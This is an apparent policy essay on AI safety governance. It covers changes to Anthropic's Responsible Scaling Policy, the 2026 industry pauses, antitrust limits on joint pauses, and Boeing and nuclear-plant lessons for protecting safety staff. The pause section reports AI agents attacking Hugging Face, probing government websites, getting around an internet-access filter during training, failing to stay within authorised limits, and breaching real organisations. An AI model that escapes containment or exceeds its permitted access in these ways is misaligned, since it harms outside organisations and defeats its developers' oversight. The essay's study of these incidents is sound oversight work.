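Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It put its models at the time at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level came with containment measures, mostly security against model theft, and with deployment measures that covered use by Anthropic as well as by customers.

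Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet these standards. It described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models it had already cleared.

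The policy included a safety margin so that a model would not become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning from 100 units onward. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next one, at 396, should give the warning while the model is still well short of 600.

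After a warning, Anthropic could continue training only if it already had the next level's containment measures and switched them on. Otherwise it had to pause and analyse the model. If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could resume after writing new tests and amending the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it while senior staff, including the chief executive, considered deleting it.

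For a safety team, Anthropic's promise to pause fixed the consequence of a test result in advance. Management could still go ahead, but only by breaking a public promise or getting the board to rewrite it. But Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and judged the results, so commercial pressure could still affect how they read an unclear result.

In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that dangerous models at other companies would not make its own acceptable. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it broadened the exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from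 the research group GovAI. A footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals six months later.

The policy did have effects before 2026. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. According to its change log, Anthropic also amended the level 3 security standard that month to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The company calls this a minor revision. That may be true, but the change still shows a weakness of any promise a company makes to itself, since the company can adjust the standard around the time it has to meet it.

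### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Situation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
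|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lag behind a model's capabilities | Pause training or delay release until they are ready | No general duty to pause, but a duty to publish the risk and the reasons for going ahead |
| Rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can count in favour of going ahead |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Same duty to pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
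| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Same duty to pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4, from July 2026, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its commitments do not cover. Employees can learn from this wording only what management would consider, whereas the 2023 policy set out what would happen after a bad test result.

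Version 3.0 makes Anthropic's restraint depend on what its competitors do. In the two-lab example, Lab A would test if it had strong evidence that Lab B was testing too. That can work when companies watch and respond to each other over years, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic needs such evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single careless or secretive company releases it from the commitment. The other case for delay applies only while Anthropic leads, and a close race may never have a clear leader.

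### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reading

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone," in an interview quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. Anthropic based its decision on a forecast, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen."

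Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Some later safeguards may also be more than any one company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation.

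In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that people had misread the old policy. He writes that Anthropic could always revise it, and that it always contained language about dropping key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports this, because its exception covered an emergency and not ordinary competition. Williams and Freund accept that the broader exception of 2024 made every commitment conditional in principle, but they add that many people took the pause promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

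Their view of the change is mixed. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting a high risk will attract less attention than a broken pledge would. They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic as the excuse. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer openness about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally.

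Williams and Freund also describe a side effect of the old promise. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. The employees who wrote the test reports were exposed to that incentive. A strict rule can thus increase the pressure on the people who supply the evidence for it, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. The same rule would be much safer if someone outside the company judged the result.

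Other companies had promised even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and they often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores predate version 3.0 and measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

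### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has one internal check that OpenAI lacks, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors. In principle this answers the objection that directors depend on investors, because the trustees do not profit from an early release.

The trust has no veto over the policy. Since 2023 the board has approved changes after consulting the trustees, so they could have objected to version 3.0 but not blocked it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, relaying TIME, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. If the trustees opposed a change, they could choose different directors, but this would be a slow way to stop a particular model.

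The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally approve each Risk Report and the decisions that follow from it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger from rivals, the board and the trust must both approve the report, which gives each a veto. A company under commercial pressure is most likely to use this argument. However, someone has to decide that the argument played a major role, and the officer interprets the policy's terms. The board could also remove the trust's veto by amending the policy.

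In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may include anything except confidential details in a public review. The trustees can therefore get a second opinion on the safety team's findings without relying on management to choose who gives it. But they have to know that something is wrong, and under the policy they would learn this mainly from company briefings and reports.

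Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, so management would find it hard to mislead the public without many people noticing. These rules are better than most in the industry, but they cover only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a permitted release is too dangerous has no breach to report. Under the 2023 version of the policy, some of those releases would have been breaches.

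### Five decisions to wait

OpenAI was the first to pause in 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI was responding to both the attack and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability.

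The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models could operate other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself would decide whether that condition was met.

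On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic made its pause public on 31 August in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches probably prompted the pause.

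Meta held back only one product. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that the company had delayed its Muse model for an unspecified time over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

These decisions refute the strongest version of the race argument, that competition never allows any company to wait. They are much weaker evidence that safety staff can prevail without a regulator. Two of the pauses followed break-ins at other organisations, and the September pause followed both an internal failure and embarrassing disclosures. By then a halt may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, since another attack could have driven away customers and led to harsher laws.

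OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence on the other side. Management gave up a planned launch, reportedly because of a test result, which is what a safety team would hope for. But OpenAI made the decision days after it had paused its training, while the whole industry was under scrutiny. It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite the testers' doubts. It is hard to tell whether the safety staff had gained influence or the summer's incidents had temporarily made the staff harder to ignore.

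Within a week of the September pause, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a company can evidently slow down for safety without giving its safety researchers independent protection. A pause temporarily protects the public from one model, but it doesn't give employees the right to ask for another pause.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's old promise would have required its summer pause. The 2023 rules based pauses mainly on a model's capabilities, while the break-ins came from badly configured tests. To make such pauses dependable, a regulator would need a second trigger, based on incidents, and access to the staff who first learn of them.

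### Appeals for a common pace

Several people inside the companies have concluded that individual restraint is not enough. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, asked for coordination or government action to control the speed of development. The request makes sense in the two-lab example, where an employee who persuades Lab A to wait mostly helps Lab B.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI industry needed to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments that had convinced him of this, according to the newsletter AI Central. The essay proposes embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI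 would match the pledge on evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

That order fits Anthropic's reasoning in February. A company can let evaluators in without falling far behind its rivals, but slowing down alone is the unilateral commitment that Anthropic had just abandoned. Anthropic had already written in version 3.0 that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. Williams and Freund replied that a company that believed this should push harder for regulation, and the essay partly answers their criticism.

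AI Central is suspicious of the whole campaign. It argues that large labs can afford audits and embedded evaluators, while developers who give their models away have no central organisation where an evaluator could be embedded. It also points out that none of the proposals deals with the poor containment that let OpenAI's agents escape. The first objection is a good reason to limit heavy duties to the largest developers. The second is weaker as an objection to protecting staff, because an embedded evaluator would have given them one more person to tell about the missing monitoring.

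Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of Muse. His position is consistent, since a company that can stop itself may see no need for others to stop it. But his approach lets each company decide when its own product is dangerous, and if one large developer stays out of an agreement, the agreement is weaker for everyone else.

President Trump was more dismissive. Axios reported in mid-September that he had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News. The accord he signed with the companies on 29 September is voluntary. Unless the federal government sets a common pace, the companies would have to agree on one themselves, and US competition law makes that risky.

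### Antitrust law and agreements to wait

In the two-lab example, a contract between the labs could replace the regulator's fine if the penalty for shipping early were large enough. But customers would wait longer for both products, and the contract would resemble an agreement between rivals to hold back supply in order to raise prices.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. A lab that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so the pauses of 2026 do not raise this problem. Joint restraint does raise it, and courts usually judge cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason." AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that courts applying this rule ask whether the cooperation stays reasonably tied to a legitimate aim and whether the firms have shaped its standards to suit themselves. Sincere concern about safety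 does not settle either question, because the court looks at the effect on competition.

The suspicion has some basis, because a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor can release its own. AI Central cites an argument that Anthropic's Project Glasswing may break the law. The project gives selected organisations exclusive access to a powerful model so that they can find security flaws. The argument is untested, but it shows how outsiders can see a safety measure as a way of limiting access.

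Companies also lack official guidance. In December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had described arrangements that would not normally cause concern. They took comments on a replacement from early 2026 until May, but AI Central later reported that they had issued nothing. One submission proposed a safe zone for joint research by firms with up to a quarter of the market. That limit might exclude the largest labs, whose agreement to wait would matter most.

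In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from useful cooperation, even if they would win. His examples include joint safety testing, shared incident reports, pooled computing power, and an agreement to pause development when a model breaches a safety threshold. The pause carries the most legal risk because it directly restricts output. Joint testing mainly requires labs to share information, which can also be commercially sensitive.

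He wants Congress to create safe harbours, modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research, that would protect specified forms of cooperation from antitrust claims. He also wants regulators to issue guidance on what labs may do together, which Anthropic requested in 2024. He would keep the core of competition law, so labs could cooperate on safety while still competing on products.

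A safe harbour for pauses would make it legal for labs to pause together, but it would not require them to. Meta or a developer in another country could decline to join. The labs that did join would need someone to verify that each had stopped, including in internal work that the others don't see. They would also need someone to decide when the pause should end, because the leading companies might otherwise prolong it to hold back a challenger. A regulator could do both, and could hear from safety staff at every participating lab before allowing training to resume.

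## Boeing: company engineers who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before a US manufacturer can sell it for use in the country, and the FAA can ground a whole fleet afterwards. But it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. This arrangement, called delegated certification, gives company staff the legal authority to make findings for the government, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have. Boeing engineers with this authority still faced pressure. Congress changed the rules in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people.

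### How delegation works

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA delegates because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than an outside inspector does, and because the agency has limited staff. The present system, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how ODA worked for that aircraft.

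The FAA first authorises a company to run an ODA unit, a group of employees who act as the FAA's representatives. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to hand to the unit. The company must then show that its design complies with the safety rules. For a delegated task, a member of the unit examines the tests and inspections and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The FAA is supposed to review this work according to risk before it issues a type certificate, its approval of the design.

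Boeing therefore supplied both the evidence and the people who judged it. It paid and supervised the unit members and, because of its long experience with delegation, also appointed them with little FAA involvement. Under the older system, the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. After 2005, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists frequent inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

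The FAA meant to delegate certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and handle the novel ones itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 unit members. That was more than 60 unit members per engineer, on top of the certification work that the FAA had kept.

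US airlines had an excellent safety record between 2010 and 2018, with one passenger death in a period when they flew more than ten million flights a year. Defenders of delegation can cite this record, but most of the aircraft in service then had been certified before 2005. The FAA certified the Boeing 787 and the 737 MAX under the new system, and later had to ground both.

### The 2016 survey

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 members took part, about a third of the unit if it was roughly as large then as in 2019. Of these, 39 percent, or about 200 engineers, had perceived potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of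 serving as both Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives.

Another 2016 survey result matters more for designing protections. According to Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Yet 29 percent worried about the consequences of doing so.

The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how many safety findings changed because of pressure. Engineers who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, or more afraid to. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, sometimes describes the 39 percent as having "experienced" pressure, which goes slightly beyond the survey's question about potential pressure. Boeing's chief engineer told Congress that the company had trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited its response. Even so, Boeing had little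 reason to exaggerate the problem in an internal survey, and two leaders of the 737 MAX programme knew the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

Some unit members may have favored Boeing without being pressured. A 2015 settlement between Boeing and the FAA required the unit's top two officials to stop advocating for the company. People who work for a company for many years may come to share its view of what is reasonable, and a rule against threats does not prevent this.

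### An engineer's questions about MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft that Airbus was offering in 2011. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle was too high. In both crashes, faulty readings from this sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

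A Boeing engineer who was also a unit member had noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015 the engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS could act on a false reading from one failed sensor or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to adjust the aircraft's balance, and the same engineer recommended examining the problem through Boeing's formal process. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and that a false sensor reading was no reason to redesign the system. Boeing made small adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the engineer's concerns.

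Boeing says its experts and pilots judged that a flight crew could handle repeated activations with well-known techniques. Nothing in the committee's account of the meeting suggests that anyone threatened the engineer, and the participants may simply have been wrong. But they assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, and Boeing had evidence against this. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic." Several unit members knew about this test over the following years and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

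The commercial motive is clearer in an earlier decision. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member approved. Boeing's lawyers later stressed that the team had kept the name MCAS, but according to the meeting record, that name was only for internal use.

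Reporting directly to the FAA might have helped the engineer, since the agency's specialists could have asked for the sensor analysis and the simulator results. But the report could also have gone no further than the people who received it. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, and they did not tell the agency's other offices.

### When FAA managers overruled FAA engineers

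Boeing did not pay the FAA's own engineers, but FAA managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour. One case concerned the 787, whose carbon-fibre wings conduct electricity poorly. Boeing had added copper foil to part of the wings to keep lightning from igniting the fuel inside. It later decided the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision.

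That June, an FAA employee objected in a memo that managers were delegating a safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the company's delivery schedule. Another FAA official told the committee that Boeing was gaming the system by building the wings first, so that it could argue that refusing approval would cost millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing improper in this, since a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk but cannot deliver it without approval.

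FAA managers rejected the recommendations of at least 18 of the agency's own officials, including 13 technical experts, in a dispute over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Managers have the right to overrule technical staff, who can be wrong, but the House committee found no persuasive answer to the experts' concerns. It attributes the FAA's failure to oversee Boeing to regulatory capture.

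FAA staff had similar worries. In a survey from late 2019 to early 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied, so the true share could be quite different. The disputes themselves are better documented, and they are a warning for AI policy. Moving safety staff from a company's payroll to a regulator's removes the company's hold over their careers, but someone at the regulator still has to support them when a refusal becomes expensive.

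### What Congress changed in 2020

Under the old rules, the FAA opened a formal action against Boeing in November 2018 over undue pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA rejected its reply. Fines had been small. Under the 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million, less than its gross profit for six hours of 2018.

In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. The FAA must now approve unit members directly, according to a House summary quoted in Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. A company can let a new member start work while the FAA decides, but for no more than 30 days. According to the statute's text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the company must first have processes that ensure the integrity of the new member's findings, and a safety management system (organised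 procedures for finding and reducing risks) that meets FAA rules.

The appointment of these engineers matters because they had been difficult to remove. The FAA could withdraw an engineer's delegated authority for poor work, but it seldom did, and in one case under the older system doing so took more than three years.

The Act also addresses pressure. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must "continuously seek to eliminate or minimize" interference with unit members' work. The law now prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering, and the text reproduced by PolicyRisk makes the individual supervisor liable to a civil penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, interference includes undue pressure and assigning unit members work unrelated to certification. The rule on unrelated work responds to the complaints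 in Boeing's survey about workload and dual roles. A manager can weaken a safety check without threatening anyone, by leaving the engineer no time for it.

Personal penalties change the incentives in a way that company fines had not, because a manager who expects credit for delivering an aircraft on time may ignore a fine that the company pays, but not one that he or she has to pay. The FAA still has to learn about the interference, usually from the engineer who suffered it. The Act makes reporting easier by requiring the FAA to appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with unit members throughout certification. This partly restores the direct relationship that the ODA system had replaced.

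Boeing continued to pay the unit members, which left it with a means of retaliation that no single conversation would reveal.

### The reform under test

Congress had ordered an outside review of the results, and a panel of industry and government experts reported to the FAA in February 2024. The panel concentrated on safety culture, safety management systems and delegation. Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its workers, and that employees who check the company's aircraft questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Training and procedures also changed so often that employees were confused.

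The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the unit's management. But Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reports that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom it furloughs. A poor ranking is much harder to challenge than a threat, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for it. The panel assessed opportunities for retaliation and did not count cases, so its finding does not establish how common retaliation was.

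The rule making safety management systems mandatory was also late. In its response to the panel's report, the Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FAA expected to finish the rule in June 2024, three and a half years after Congress had required it. Boeing had already adopted such a system voluntarily, but the panel found that Boeing's employees did not thoroughly understand the procedures.

While the expert panel was finishing its report, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The FAA grounded the model for nearly a month, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. The agency also barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production. The accident was a manufacturing failure, so it is only indirect evidence about engineers who certify designs. But the FAA's response affected Boeing's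 revenue immediately, while a fine might have taken years and cost much less. While it lasts, a limit on output also reduces the schedule pressure that unit members had complained about.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven were for the FAA and two were for both. The agency said it was tracking each one to completion.

A year later, in September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the violations involved quality control in the factories where Boeing and its supplier built the 737. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

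This allegation is the most direct test of the 2020 law, and it offers evidence both for and against the law's effectiveness. Almost three years after the ban on interference, a Boeing employee was apparently still willing to put a delivery date ahead of a safety finding. But the unit member had reached the right finding, and the FAA learned of the pressure and treated it as a violation in itself. The proposed fine is small for a company of Boeing's size, especially since it also covered hundreds of other violations. It may deter such pressure less than the knowledge that the FAA can find out about it.

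### From aircraft to AI models

A government could similarly authorise some of a frontier AI developer's safety staff to make safety findings on its behalf, and the government would have to approve their appointment. Like Boeing's engineers, these employees would know the product and see problems early. A new agency would struggle to hire enough experts of its own. Licensed private verifiers would be more independent of the company but would know less about its daily work.

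Boeing's experience suggests that such a law should give the regulator a say in the pay, transfer and dismissal of the people it designates, since the power to approve their appointments didn't stop Boeing from punishing its engineers through rankings. An AI company could use unvested shares to punish employees in the same way. The law should also require these employees to pass on serious concerns even when no rule has been broken, because permission to speak was not enough in the case of MCAS. It should make contact with the regulator part of their job. OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over how he communicated with METR would have been easier to judge if a statute had defined what he could share and with whom.

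AI lacks some important conditions that aviation has. A unit member who refuses to approve an aircraft can usually point to a detailed requirement that it fails. AI safety staff mostly have their own company's framework, which management can rewrite. Even in aviation, standards were weakest where the technology was new. Participants in the June 2016 meeting dismissed the concerns about MCAS partly because they saw no violation, and after the crashes Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. An FAA-commissioned review team found no studies supporting the official guidance on how quickly pilots react. Much of frontier AI is also new technology with weak standards, so a delegate who could object only to violations could raise few concerns.

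Boeing also cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate, which is why a unit member's refusal matters. Without a comparable licence for AI models, a delegated finding would only be official advice that the company could ignore. The licence would also have to apply earlier than the certificate does in aviation. Bahrami could tolerate the unapproved 787 wings because they endangered nobody until Boeing delivered the aircraft. An AI model can do harm before any customer uses it, as in the Hugging Face attack, so safety staff would need the power to refuse internal deployment and perhaps some training runs.

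Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, and both need certificates, so neither can gain an advantage by refusing to be certified. They can still compete to get certified faster, as happened with the 737 MAX. An AI regulator would face more developers, including foreign ones and some that give their models away. It would also have less time, because AI companies release new models every few months, while the 737 MAX took about five years to develop and certify. If OpenAI cut some safety tests to days, as the Financial Times reported, the 30 days the FAA has to approve a new unit member could be longer than the whole testing period.

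Finally, delegation protects only the people the regulator designates. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned Boeing in 2018 that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering safety, and he asked the company to stop the production line. Boeing kept the line running, and its directors did not answer the letters he sent them before and after the second crash. The FAA interviewed him only after five months and pressure from Congress. The House committee found no evidence that the factory problems contributed to either crash. Pierson was not a unit member, so the ban on interfering with unit members would not have covered him. A similar AI law would not cover an engineer outside the safety team who noticed that nobody was monitoring a model.

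## Nuclear plants: a regulator orders protection for staff who raise concerns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, enforces a rule that protects any plant employee who raises a safety concern. The law that protects Boeing's delegated engineers is narrower and does not cover their colleagues in the factory. In 1996 the NRC went further and refused to let the three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut restart until their owner had changed how it treated employees who raised concerns. Five years later, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running past the date by which it had wanted an inspection. The owner then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid to a thin inner lining.

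### Inspectors at every plant

The NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors. According to an NRC description of the programme, they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. Employees can also bring allegations directly to the inspectors. The inspectors work for the government, so a plant's owner cannot dismiss them or cut their pay.

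An inspector who spends years at one plant may still grow close to the people who run it. The NRC discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees, and its current inspection manual (NRC, 2026) requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. It also limits how long they can stay at one plant. The limit was five years in 1997, when NRC staff were already weighing objectivity against experience and struggling to fill vacancies (NRC, 1997). It later rose to seven years, and NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised it to ten because the agency still could not fill the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) explains that having to move at least every seven years made the job hard to staff. Neither document mentions the risk to objectivity that the limit is meant to reduce.

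### The ban on retaliation

*Employee protection* (2011), an NRC rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids plant owners and contractors from dismissing employees, or penalising them through pay or working conditions, for telling the employer or the NRC about a possible violation. The rule also protects employees who testify before Congress or who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful. Employment contracts and settlements may not discourage employees from doing any of these things.

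If a company breaks the rule, the employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence, but it does not obtain remedies for the employee.

Employers may still dismiss people who have raised concerns if the reasons are legitimate. OpenAI says it had such reasons for firing Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Under a similar rule for AI, the three could have taken their case to an agency that could order their reinstatement. But the nuclear rule, like California law, might not have protected their contacts with METR, because its list of protected activities does not mention private groups.

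The NRC also wants plants to act before any retaliation occurs. In *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the NRC says it expects each plant to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment," in which employees can raise concerns with management and the NRC without fear. It reasons that employees who believe a colleague suffered for speaking up may keep quiet about the next problem. It suggests training supervisors, partly so that employees do not assume that cost and schedule pressure has made their managers unwilling to listen.

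This is a statement of policy, and it does not require any plant to set up a separate channel for concerns. A company whose workers were afraid to speak up might therefore have broken no rule if nobody could prove retaliation. At Millstone, the NRC enforced the expectation by making it a condition of restarting the reactors.

### Millstone before the order

Millstone belonged to Northeast Utilities, which ran it through a subsidiary, the Northeast Nuclear Energy Company. An NRC review of one engineer's case, published without the engineer's name, describes concerns about spent fuel and a valve at Unit 1, the oldest reactor. The engineer told the company that its task force was not addressing these concerns, then took them to the company's internal safety concerns programme and to the NRC.

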